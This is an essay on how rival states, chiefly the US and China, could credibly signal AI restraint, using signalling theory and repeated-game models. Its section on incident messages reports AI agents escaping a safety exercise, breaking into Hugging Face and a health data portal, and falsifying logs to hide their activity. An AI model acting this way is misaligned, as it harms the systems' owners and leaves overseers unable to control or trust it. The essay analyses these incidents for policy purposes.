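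A state that refused to say that humans should control AI would alarm its rivals, so nearly every state says so. Leaders can also let a declaration lapse without withdrawing it. In 2023 the G7, a group of rich democracies, was promoting "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. As Lawfare noted, the word "safety" does not appear in the statement on AI that G7 leaders issued in Canada in 2025.

A rival learns more about a government from a few embarrassing incident reports than from the agreement that set up the reporting channel. An exploiter loses little by agreeing to report accidents, but a government that reports one its rival would never have discovered gives up information it could have kept secret.

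Published evaluations give a rival useful technical information, but the developer picks the tests. Missing evaluations are also hard to interpret. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, in The Korea Times, cites a count by the research group Concordia AI, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety results alongside any release over the past year. When half of them report no results, one company's silence is weak evidence that it has something to hide, though it would be stronger evidence if publication were the norm.

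Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing an independent evaluator inside each frontier laboratory, with an employee's access while models are still in training. A company with something to conceal would risk exposure by accepting an evaluator. But an evaluator who reports only to the US government gives no direct evidence to the Chinese government, which may suspect that the evaluator would keep quiet about a military project. The measure would work as a signal between states only if the rival state received the findings from someone it had reason to believe.

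A cap on computing power is informative only if it makes a state use less than it otherwise would. A state that owns 100,000 advanced chips gives nothing up by promising not to use more than 200,000. Even a cap that does constrain the state is easy to reverse, because the state still has the idle chips. By contrast, declaring the locations of its data centres doesn't slow a state's AI development, but the state can't take the information back, and a rival could use it to choose targets.

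A sender gives up the most by pausing, but a rival still has to work out why it paused. A state that is behind may want everyone to stop. A company may have run out of money. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that firms whose computing costs outrun their funding may postpone or scale back training. A pause by a well-funded leader with a model ready to train is therefore much stronger evidence of restraint than the same announcement from a struggling follower.

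### Reassuring a rival that fears domination

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, concerns a promise by the United States not to threaten other states' survival even if AI made it able to, which would not involve slowing AI down. The paper starts from the fear that AI might give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way by every form of power and to keep that position indefinitely. It isn't clear that such an advantage is possible, but a government that expected to face one might start a war to prevent it. The United States therefore has its own reasons to make the promise.

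Putting invented numbers into the paper's model shows why sunk costs cannot make that promise credible. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a preventive war, and dominating the adversary would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would accept up to 60, because avoiding the war saves it 10 and lets it gain 50 later. A dishonest, aggressive government would therefore accept any sunk cost that an honest, restrained one would. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

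This seems to contradict CSET, which recommends all four kinds of cost, but the two works concern different stakes. An exploiter may decide that deceiving a rival isn't worth the cost when the gain is modest, but it will accept that cost to gain lasting dominance.

Tied hands could work, in theory, if breaking the promise cost at least 50. Both kinds of government would then keep their word. The adversary would still not know which kind it faced, but it would not need to know. A promise can thus be binding while revealing nothing about the state that makes it. (In the model, tied hands can also separate the two kinds, but only if an aggressive government would rather fight at once than hold the advantage and leave it unused.)

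It is hard to find anyone who could impose a penalty of 50. American voters may not want to, particularly if the United States gained from the breach. Other countries normally punish a cheat by treating it worse in later dealings, but a state with overwhelming power may not care.

Patell and Guest suggest a package of partial measures that the United States could begin now:

- Diplomats could keep repeating the assurance, which at least gives adversaries fresh evidence as governments change.
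- Developers could write respect for other states' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave.
- Presidents could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force.
- The Pentagon could open its most secret weapons programmes to more scrutiny by Congress when the weapons come from AI.
- Congress could tighten its control over first strikes and covert action.

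Several of these commitments could fail to work as intended. New rules for secret AI weapons might convince an adversary that such weapons were close. Legal definitions might also exclude AI attacks. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress before war defined a significant conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. A first strike by AI systems might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

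The stronger options are speculative. Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would give a third party something valuable and forfeit it if it broke its promise. Chips are a more promising choice than money, because AI-driven growth could make the sum trivial. The United States could house many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. The host would have to act quickly, because a state able to crush its adversary might also be able to take its chips back.

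"Active shields" are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up a large share of the arsenal, and their sensors would have to withstand tricks by both their owner and the enemy. Automatic degradation would lock or destroy important American assets, such as the power supply of military data centres, if a monitoring system detected an American first strike. The UN sanctions on Iran are a partial precedent, since they were to return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept mechanisms like these today.

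In principle, a government could also make domination impossible by building only AI systems that lack the relevant abilities or refuse to use them. An adversary would then have to verify that the known systems were harmless and that no secret ones existed. It would also have to worry about the next generation of systems, which today's AI will help to build, and about ordinary scientific research that happened to produce a weapon.

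Credibility is hardest to achieve when an American monopoly on powerful AI is certain. Suppose an adversary would lose 100 if the United States dominated it and 10 by fighting a preventive war. It does better to fight if it thinks the chance of domination is above 10%. If it is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington would use it to dominate, American reassurance has to lower that 50% to below 10%. Now suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would get there first. The overall risk falls to 12.5%, and reassurance only has to lower the chance of misuse from 50% to below 40%. Modest measures might be enough. If so, they are most useful while the outcome of the race is still in doubt, because they will be much less persuasive once the American lead is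 clear.

### Measures taken for domestic reasons

China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services are binding law for companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Some companies must complete a security assessment and file with regulators before launch, and officials can inspect training data and algorithms, as Zhao explained to The Indian Express. Companies spend money and time complying. But the Chinese government has strong reasons to control what chatbots tell its citizens whether it hopes to cooperate with the United States or to overtake it, so the rules are poor evidence of which it intends.

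The rules show that Beijing can intervene in its companies to stop a product. That bears on whether China could keep a promise to limit frontier AI, though it does not show whether China would make one. However, the rules have gaps. Zhao pointed out that a company that only releases a model's weights, the trained numbers that anyone can download and run, may not count as providing a service to the public.

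American leaders have given China little credit for this. President Trump told CBS News in November 2026 that "China has no guardrails" beyond what Xi decides. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety as rogue bots and Nvidia scandal* (2026) contrasted his remark with Beijing's complex rules on how people may use AI.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) deals more directly with frontier AI, but it isn't binding. TC260, a national standards committee, released it on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's cybersecurity week, with guidance from the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface, the committee warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that people may be unable to foresee or control its speed and direction. The framework also makes promoting AI innovation the first priority. It says developers should check safety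 during training, but it gives outside evaluators no legal right to observe these checks.

The framework's timing is weak evidence that it was an overture to the United States. It came out shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, but TC260 had also published versions in September 2024 and September 2025. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson cited the framework the day after its release, when answering questions about warnings from the American AI industry. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains the yearly editions as a way to keep the internet regulator influential while it holds back from new binding laws.

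The content is better evidence than the timing. China's interest in mutual restraint depends partly on how seriously its leaders take a loss of control, and documents written for Chinese engineers are reasonable evidence of those leaders' views. Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the previous edition set out how technical experts and policy advisers understood the risks. It added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while keeping the Communist Party's long-standing focus on information content. However, the views of experts and advisers may differ from the Politburo's, and TC260 published the new edition with a complete English text, so it was also writing for foreign readers.

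China also defines AI safety more broadly than the United States does. Clause 2.1.4(c) of the framework lists supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls among the inherent safety risks of AI, according to the South Korean outlet OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. Under that definition, a Chinese negotiator could present lifting American chip controls as a safety measure.

China is drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. This could make everyone safer, including Americans. But to learn whether China would reciprocate restraint, an American government would need to see China accept a limit that served no domestic purpose, or tighten a limit when the United States tightened its own and relax it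 when the United States did not.

### When a company's promise speaks for its state

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, separately from the ministers' declaration. Most were American, and one, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, setting out which risks it considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below an intolerable level.

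By the deadline, most of the large American signatories had published a framework, at least in draft, but Zhipu had not. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to check whether it has kept its promise to hold back a model, because each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it. Concordia found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results. Most of the ten never signed in Seoul, so this is not a measure of compliance, but it suggests that disclosure was still far from routine two years later.

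Companies can also send costly signals. *Decoding Intentions* gives the example of Anthropic, which gave up revenue by holding back its model Claude until a competitor had released something similar, to avoid hastening a race. Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, when it came out. Anthropic's restraint may not have lasted. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, relays the complaint that Anthropic's leaders had given investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, then released models that did so without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Whether or not that complaint is fair, the delay showed what Anthropic wanted when it had few customers, which is poor evidence of what it would do with many and even weaker evidence of what the American government would do.

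Rival governments do not always distinguish a company from its state. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by an American company, as an extension of American power. These writers had no comparable reason to treat a company's promises as America's. A government can buy or commandeer what a company builds, and the company cannot stop it from commissioning the same system from another developer. In 2025 the Pentagon gave four American developers contracts worth up to $200 million each.

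A company's promise is evidence of the state's position mainly when the state has backed it with its own authority, by writing it into law, making it a condition of government contracts, or penalising a company that breaks it. Open disagreement between companies and the state is also informative. In 2026, leading American developers called for slower progress and the president refused, saying he didn't want to put the country in a "deep second position", as Khaleej Times reported. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the companies were not speaking for the US government.

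In China, company decisions are harder to distinguish from state decisions. According to the same report, some Chinese companies are deliberately weakening their models' hacking abilities. This is evidence about the state if regulators told them to do it, but not if they did it to protect their sales abroad, and foreigners usually cannot tell which.

### A message that says "this was not an attack"

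In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The next incident might set two rivals against each other, though neither of these did. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted an article by the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who found it unclear how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that agents inside the other's infrastructure were not a deliberate attack.

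Suppose Chinese officials find American agents in a power company's network, and think that 80 out of 100 such intrusions would be accidents and 20 would be attacks. Washington would deny an attack in every case, so a denial alone leaves the chance of an attack at 20%. Suppose Washington also sends the kind of evidence it would provide in 60% of accidents but only 5% of attacks. The chance of an attack then falls to 1 in 49, or 2%. If the evidence does not arrive, the chance rises to 19 in 51, or 37%. Once China knows that such evidence could exist, an innocent American government that withholds it, perhaps to protect a company's secrets, looks considerably more guilty than before.

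Records kept by the sender are weak evidence, because the sender or the agents could alter them. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*, nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Evidence is stronger when the victim can check it against its own systems. The Standard reported that Hugging Face analysed the intrusion itself, using an open-weight model from Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work. A government could hand over the addresses, passwords and methods the agents had used, which the other side could then confirm and use to shut the agents out.

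An early warning is also strong evidence of an accident, because an attacker has little reason to warn a victim who has noticed nothing. Records from before the diplomatic crisis are hard to dismiss as excuses. OpenAI reported the July incident to the European Union's AI Office, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this with American state laws that may be ill-equipped for such events. A dated report to a regulator in a third country would support a later claim that an intrusion was accidental, as would signs that the same agents had broken into targets at home.

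A statement by the Chinese company Tencent shows how little a message conveys without such support. In October 2026, investigators with roots in California reported that agents linked to Tencent had been seeking information from a map application. Tencent's AI division replied that some agents had browsed the web in ways it had not intended, that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models, and that its review had found "no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination". This may well be true, but Tencent was reviewing its own conduct, and a company with something to hide could have said the same.

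The channel the two governments agreed on in September could carry better information if each government knew what was happening in its own country's laboratories. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both would first have to require major companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He expected the work to need dedicated technical staff. If companies don't have to report incidents to their own government, an American official might sincerely deny an attack while knowing less about it than the Chinese engineers who found it.

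A message may fail to calm the other side even if they believe it. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* describes research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving of errors by AI-directed systems than of human errors, and may want to punish a rival for delegating lethal decisions to a machine. That finding concerns military accidents, such as shooting down an aircraft, and may not apply to a stray commercial agent. If it does, blaming an AI would be a worse excuse than blaming an officer's mistake. The excuse would also become less believable with repeated use, because a state could blame runaway agents for its deliberate attacks.

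### Transparency and secrets

Apart from a pause, the most informative measures in the table are inspection and declarations or caps on computing power, but these also expose the most secrets. Details that would show a rival that a model is safe might also help the rival build one, and a list of data centres is useful to saboteurs. A state could therefore have honest reasons to refuse inspectors. As the power-company example shows, honest secrecy also makes dishonest secrecy harder to recognise.

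Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, accepts the problem but thinks research can reduce it. His *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the November 2024 US election, sets a demanding standard. Outsiders should be able to confirm that a developer is not about to cause or enable a catastrophe by accident or let a dangerous model be stolen, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that it has no plan to harm others. Any change of plan should be visible early enough for others to act.

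The encouraging precedents come from arms control. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's nuclear sites under carefully designed rules, and inspectors routinely check chemical factories without taking their trade secrets. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested whether they could measure underground nuclear explosions. Brundage proposes similar trials for AI, starting with commercial systems and perhaps moving on to military ones. Neutral auditors could confirm a claim without passing on the evidence behind it. Rivals could release information in small steps, each waiting for the other to match its last release. Whistleblowers anywhere could earn rewards for revealing a secret data centre or a doctored test.

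The whistleblower scheme fits signalling theory particularly well, although Brundage does not argue for it in those terms. A state risks little by letting its engineers collect such rewards unless it has a hidden programme, which anyone working on it could then expose. The scheme would be difficult to introduce in a country that treats such disclosures as treason.

AI commitments are harder to verify than these precedents suggest. Inspectors can count missiles and take samples at a chemical plant, but AI is a general-purpose technology, and the same model can tutor children or plan a cyberattack. Brundage concedes this, and notes that the Volkswagen emissions scandal showed how hard it can be to verify claims even about cars. In 2024 no test that companies had run before releasing a model came close to the standard he set. The reply to the secrecy objection therefore justifies funding the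 research, but does not yet justify believing an unverified promise. Even if the research succeeds, nobody would be obliged to use the results, and some armed forces may prefer to look dangerous to deter an attack.

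## Conditional cooperation in repeated games

A government that can neither verify a rival's promise nor read its motives may still be able to rely on the rival's self-interest. An exploiter races in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If the two states face the same choice repeatedly, however, an exploiter may hold back for purely selfish reasons, because racing now may lead the other side to race later. A reciprocator already prefers mutual restraint, so repetition matters most when the rival is an exploiter, the kind a government fears.

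### How much the future has to count

Let *w* be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. It depends on the state's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A perfectly patient state that sees a 10% chance of the contest ending before the next round has a *w* of 0.9.

The harshest conditional strategy is permanent retaliation, or the grim trigger. A state using it shows restraint until its rival first races, and then races for ever. An exploiter that cheats gets 5 instead of 3 in the first round, a gain of 2, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. Weighted by *w*, *w*² and so on, those losses add up to 2*w*/(1 − *w*), so cheating brings no net gain when *w* is at least 0.5. In general, this threshold is (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), where *T* is the payoff for racing against a restrained rival, *R* the payoff for mutual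 restraint and *P* the payoff for mutual racing. Here that is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Axelrod (2000) notes in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* that no conditional strategy can sustain cooperation at a lower weight on future payoffs (*w*) than permanent retaliation, because none punishes cheating more severely. Tit-for-tat needs a higher *w* because it stops punishing as soon as the rival returns to restraint. A rival can therefore alternate between cheating and restraint, collecting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. This beats the steady 3 from mutual restraint unless *w* is at least two thirds.

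These thresholds assume that the response comes in the next round. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, allows for the time a state needs to notice a violation and react. Suppose a state can cheat for *L* rounds before permanent retaliation begins. It gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round afterwards. This is no better than getting 3 in every round if *w* raised to the power *L* is at least 0.5, which means that the state gives the first round of punishment at least half the weight of the present round.

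| Rounds before the response (*L*) | Weight needed if restraint brings each state 3 | Weight needed if it brings one state 2 and the other 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

If a round lasts three months and the response to cheating takes a year, even a perfectly patient exploiter will cheat once it believes the chance of the contest ending in each quarter is above about 16%. If the response takes three years, the threshold is about 6%.

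The last column illustrates another of Fearon's results, that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce because the state with the worse terms has more to gain by cheating. A weak state will accept worse terms than a strong one, since it suffers more when cooperation fails. If the disadvantaged state's payoff from mutual racing were −1 instead of 1, its threshold for an immediate response would fall from 0.75 back to 0.5.

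A state can also lower its own threshold by handing over something it forfeits if it cheats. A bond worth 1 that the state loses as soon as it races halves the gain from cheating and reduces the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33. Axelrod discusses work by Raub and Weesie showing that such "hostages" can also reduce the victim's loss and serve as a signal about the state that offers them.

Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual racing remains a stable outcome at any weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a folk theorem under which indefinitely repeated play can settle at any level of mutual cooperation, from none to complete.

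In theory, a known final round also prevents cooperation. Both states would race in that round because neither could be punished afterwards. They would then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they would race in that one too, and so on back to the first round. The same reasoning applies if the chance of another round shrinks predictably, because at some point the threat of punishment no longer outweighs the gain from racing. In practice, people cooperate in long games of fixed length about as much as in open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds. The argument requires each side to be certain that the other reasons this way, and real players seldom are.

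A long future can also delay agreement, because it gives both sides a reason to hold out for better terms. Fearon models the negotiation as a contest in which each state holds out for the version of the deal that favours it. If neither gives in at once, halving the rate at which both discount the future doubles the expected delay. Governments that expect any deal to collapse have no reason to bargain seriously. Serious negotiations therefore tend to happen where enforcement already looks feasible, so their success rate is a poor guide to cases where states never negotiated seriously.

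### Axelrod's tournaments

The threshold does not determine which strategy a state should follow. In 1979 Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs to play it. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points a match, where unbroken mutual cooperation would have earned 600. Axelrod then told entrants the results and held a second tournament with matches of unknown length. Tit-for-tat won again, against 61 other entries.

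Permanent retaliation came 7th in the first tournament and 52nd in the second, although it can sustain cooperation with a lower weight on future payoffs than tit-for-tat needs. Some programs defected occasionally to test whether the other program would retaliate, and permanent retaliation never cooperated again after the first defection. It also could not announce its threat in advance. A government can, but if the other side defected, it would have to carry out a punishment that also hurts itself.

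Later work has made tit-for-tat look less exceptional. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code of the entries and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so a different program could have won the original tournament by chance. The field also favoured tit-for-tat, because programs cooperated 75% of the time on average and many entrants, knowing the result of the first tournament, had designed theirs to cooperate with programs like it.

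In a more varied field of 272 strategies, Borufsen's program placed 16th, the highest of the original entries. Machine learning had produced most of the strategies above it. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports that tit-for-tat did not win any of 50,000 repetitions of a tournament with 176 strategies.

The results also depended on the tournament's format. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, split the programs from Axelrod's first tournament into three groups of five and sent the winner of each group to a final. Across all 756,756 possible divisions, tit-for-tat won 11% of the time, and the program that had originally finished second won 30%. But one of the eight programs that Axelrod classed as never defecting first won 99.7% of the time. The tournaments are therefore much better evidence against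 defecting first than for tit-for-tat in particular.

Total points are also an odd measure of success for two governments. Tit-for-tat won the tournament by doing fairly well with many partners, but it can never outscore the program it is playing, and it came last when Rapoport and colleagues counted matches won instead of points. A government with one main rival cannot make up its losses with other partners, and a government that cares mostly about staying ahead would not consider that record a success.

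### When one side misreads the other

In Axelrod's tournaments, every program saw its opponent's last move correctly. Suppose instead that the United States and China are both following tit-for-tat and showing restraint, but the United States mistakes China's restraint for racing in one quarter. The United States races in the next quarter, while China, having seen only restraint, holds back. In the quarter after that, China races and the United States returns to restraint, because each is copying the other's last move. They keep taking turns racing until another misreading either restores cooperation or sets both racing at once.

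If two states each copy the other's last move but sometimes misread it, in the long run they spend equal time in each of the four cells of the payoff table. Each then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 per round instead of 3. Making errors rarer only delays this outcome. If each side misreads 5% of the other's moves, there is a 56% chance of at least one misreading within eight quarters. Permanent retaliation does even worse, because a single misreading leaves both states with 1 per round from then on.

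When Knight and colleagues added noise to the second tournament by reversing 1% of the moves, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten.

### How much forgiveness is safe

Generous tit-for-tat copies the rival's last move but lets some apparent violations pass. Per Molander calculated how often it can do this without making cheating profitable. A very patient rival that cheats once and then returns to restraint gains 2 in the first round. In the next round it gets 0 instead of 3 if the other side retaliates, so with a forgiveness rate of *g* it loses 3(1 − *g*) on average. Cheating is therefore unprofitable as long as *g* is at most one third. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 25% for these payoffs, but its printed formula gives one third.) A rival that raced in every round would average 1 + 4*g*, which matches the payoff of 3 from mutual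 restraint only when *g* is one half, so the limit on *g* comes from deterring occasional cheating.

Forgiving one third of defections recovers most of the payoff lost to errors. After one side races by mistake, the resulting feud lasts three rounds on average. Two states that each misread 1% of moves have an average payoff of about 2.98 a round, or about 2.91 if they misread 5%, compared with 2.25 for ordinary tit-for-tat.

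A state can safely forgive fewer violations when its rival is less patient, because punishment comes a round later. The highest safe rate of forgiveness is 1 − 2/(3*w*), which is 26% when *w* is 0.9, 17% when it is 0.8, and zero when it is two thirds. Undetected violations also lower the safe rate, because they go unpunished just as forgiven ones do. If monitoring catches only 80% of a very patient rival's violations, the state can safely forgive about 17% of those it catches. If monitoring catches fewer than two thirds, the state cannot safely forgive any.

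Forgiveness also has to be unpredictable. A state playing tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two violations in a row. A rival that knows this can race in every other round and collect payoffs of 5, 3, 5, 3, while the forgiving state gets 0, 3, 0, 3. A government that always forgave a first offence or accepted a particular excuse would invite the same exploitation.

Contrite tit-for-tat deals with a state's own mistakes. A state that has broken the agreement by accident accepts its rival's retaliation without responding, which ends the feud. For instance, if American companies' agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network, the American government could let a proportionate Chinese countermeasure pass. This works only if the state at fault knows that it is at fault. After a misreading, neither side thinks it is at fault, because one believes it is punishing a violation and the other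 believes it is the victim of one. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generosity was highly effective against opponents that had not adapted to errors, and that contrition was even more effective against those that had.

The strategy win-stay lose-shift takes no account of who was at fault. It repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. If one of two such players races by mistake, both race in the next round, receive 1 each, and then return to restraint. But an opponent that always races alternates between payoffs of 5 and 1 against it, an average of 3, which is as much as a partner that always shows restraint gets. The strategy itself averages 0.5 against that opponent. Win-stay lose-shift came to dominate most of the populations in one set of evolutionary simulations by Martin Nowak and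 Karl Sigmund, but it did badly when Wu and Axelrod tried it in a noisy version of the second tournament.

An earlier set of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations suggests that generosity can succeed once a stricter strategy has driven out exploiters. Exploiters took over most of the populations that contained only strategies reacting to the opponent's last move. When a strategy close to tit-for-tat was present from the start, it survived in small numbers, drove out the exploiters once they had few players left to exploit, and then gave way to a more generous version of itself.

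With these payoffs, a forgiving reply repairs cooperation when the apparent violation was a mistake, or a response to one, and the rival will answer restraint with restraint. It invites exploitation when the rival can expect forgiveness or poor monitoring to spare it punishment more than 1 − 2/(3*w*) of the time. A state can therefore forgive a rival it distrusts if it does so rarely enough. More frequent errors strengthen the case for generosity only up to a point. If a state's readings of its rival were no better than chance, its replies would be random too, and the rival would do best to race all the time.

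### What a record of cooperation reveals

Repetition can give even an exploiter a reason to cooperate, which makes cooperation harder to interpret. Suppose an exploiter knows that a contest will last ten rounds and that its rival will retaliate permanently if it cheats. It gets a total of 14 if it races from the start, but 32 if it cooperates for nine rounds and cheats in the tenth. Because a reciprocator would also cooperate for those nine rounds, a rival that initially put the chance of facing a reciprocator at 30% should still put it at 30% after nine rounds of compliance.

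Even in a game of fixed length, a slight chance that the rival will reward cooperation, or that the rival believes the player will reward it, can be enough to make a selfish player cooperate early on. The selfish player benefits from imitating a reciprocator because some players might really be reciprocators.

Two states that both follow tit-for-tat also learn little about each other. Tit-for-tat cooperates throughout against any opponent that never cheats first, so a state using it never finds out whether the other would have retaliated against cheating or tolerated any amount of it. Retaliation is a little more informative, since it shows that a state was watching and able to respond.

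A rival reveals its preferences when it cooperates even though cheating would have given it a higher payoff. Suppose *w* is 0.8, so that permanent retaliation lowers an exploiter's payoffs in later rounds by a total of 8, which outweighs the usual gain of 2 from cheating. If a breakthrough raised the payoff for racing from 5 to 20 for one round, the gain would be 17 and an exploiter would race. A rival that held back in that round would give strong evidence that it was not an exploiter, more than it had given in all the earlier ordinary rounds combined.

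A rival's restraint is informative only if it knew it had an opportunity to cheat and believed it could get away with it. If American monitoring of Chinese data centres failed for six months, China knew of the failure, and later checks showed that it had kept to an agreed cap, the United States would have some evidence that China would comply without being watched. If China had thought it was being watched, its compliance would show only that deterrence worked. A state could create such opportunities on purpose, but it would bear the loss if the rival cheated.

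A government that only needs its rival to keep to a cap this year can rely on even an exploiter, as long as the threshold holds. The rival's type becomes important when conditions change, for example if violations become harder to detect or the contest nears its end.

### Where AI rivalry departs from the model

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) found that laboratory participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had. Whether governments can respond reliably to each other's moves depends on several conditions that the model assumes.

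The model treats restraint by one side as equivalent to restraint by the other. But an American limit on training runs and a Chinese rule on security assessments have no common unit, and each government is likely to value its own measure more highly. If each counts the other's measures at half their real value and replies with what it thinks is an equal measure, a first step worth 8 draws a reply worth 4, which draws one worth 2. Cooperation fades even though both sides believe they are reciprocating fully. Random forgiveness is a poor remedy because each side always errs by undervaluing the other's measures.

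The standard game has both sides move at once, whereas governments often wait to see what the other side does. This difference is less of a problem. Axelrod reviews several ways of modelling moves in sequence and thinks the main conclusion holds in all of them.

Conditional cooperation also requires states to be able to see each other's moves. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, connects cooperation between states to their "recognition and control capabilities", roughly the ability to tell cooperation from defection and to respond to it. A secret training run is harder to recognise than a product launch. Axelrod suggests treating a round as the time it takes to observe a change in the other side's behaviour and implement a response, which in an arms race might be an annual budget cycle. If AI capabilities improve much faster than governments can detect changes and respond,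 a years-long contest may contain only a few rounds.

It is also unclear whether the interaction will continue long enough to sustain cooperation. If each quarter brings a 10% chance that the contest ends or that a new leader abandons the policy, *w* is at most 0.9, and permanent retaliation deters only violations that draw a response within six quarters. The known end of a president's term acts as a last round only if both sides expect cooperation to stop then, so it does less harm to a commitment that the next president is likely to inherit. A belief that one side is about to win for good would damage cooperation much more.

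The model also treats each state as a single actor. Fearon notes that states are not unitary, and that the need for agreement among agencies and interest groups can make new offers difficult. A rival may mistake a company's decision for the government's, or see one department's rule as an answer to another department's offer. Chinese officials following tit-for-tat in November 2026 would have had to decide whether to copy the American chip rule or the promise of joint guardrails.

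### Linking AI to trade and chips

The simplest version of the model also treats AI in isolation from other issues, so a government can punish another's racing only by racing too. Governments can create other ways to punish racing by linking AI commitments to trade, chips or other issues.

The best argument for linkage is that it can enforce an agreement that would otherwise fail. Suppose *w* is 0.8 and a hidden violation benefits the violator for four rounds before the rival responds. Because 0.8⁴ is 0.41, below one half, permanent retaliation over AI alone is not enough to deter the violation. The violator gains about 5.9 before the response and loses about 4.1 after it. If the rival would also end a trade arrangement worth 4 a round to the violator, the loss rises to about 12.3, which exceeds the gain. Linkage can also balance an uneven deal by giving a state that concedes more on AI something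 on trade, which would lower the value of *w* it needs to keep its word.

A threat to end a profitable trade arrangement over a suspected AI violation may be hard to believe, because carrying it out would also hurt the state that made it. Linking issues in this way also spreads mistakes. If a state wrongly sees a violation in 5% of rounds on each of two unrelated issues, it has a false alarm on at least one of them in nearly 10% of rounds, and under full linkage each false alarm disrupts both. Linkage also makes signals harder to read, since a new tariff might be a punishment for something a laboratory did or might concern only steel.

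Larger packages may also take longer to agree on. In Fearon's model, states hold out longer when the two versions of a deal differ more, so adding trade to the negotiations could delay an AI agreement. Additions that brought the two versions closer together could instead speed it up.

Chips are the most natural thing to link to AI and possibly the most dangerous, because they can make a government more capable if it cheats. Suppose a government rewards its rival's restraint by selling it advanced chips. If those chips raise the rival's payoff for racing against a restrained opponent from 5 to 7 and leave the other payoffs unchanged, the threshold for permanent retaliation rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Renting out computing power from data centres that the seller controls would be safer, since the seller could cut off access after a violation, but only after detecting it.

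## Decisive leads, hidden progress and the time left to respond

AI development differs from a repeated game, in which both sides face the same choice in every round whatever they did before, because progress accumulates. A state that races for a year keeps what it has built, and if its lead grows large enough, it may never need its rival's cooperation again. A disaster could also end the contest for both sides. Progress can be hidden too, since a laboratory can advance for months before outsiders see any sign of it.

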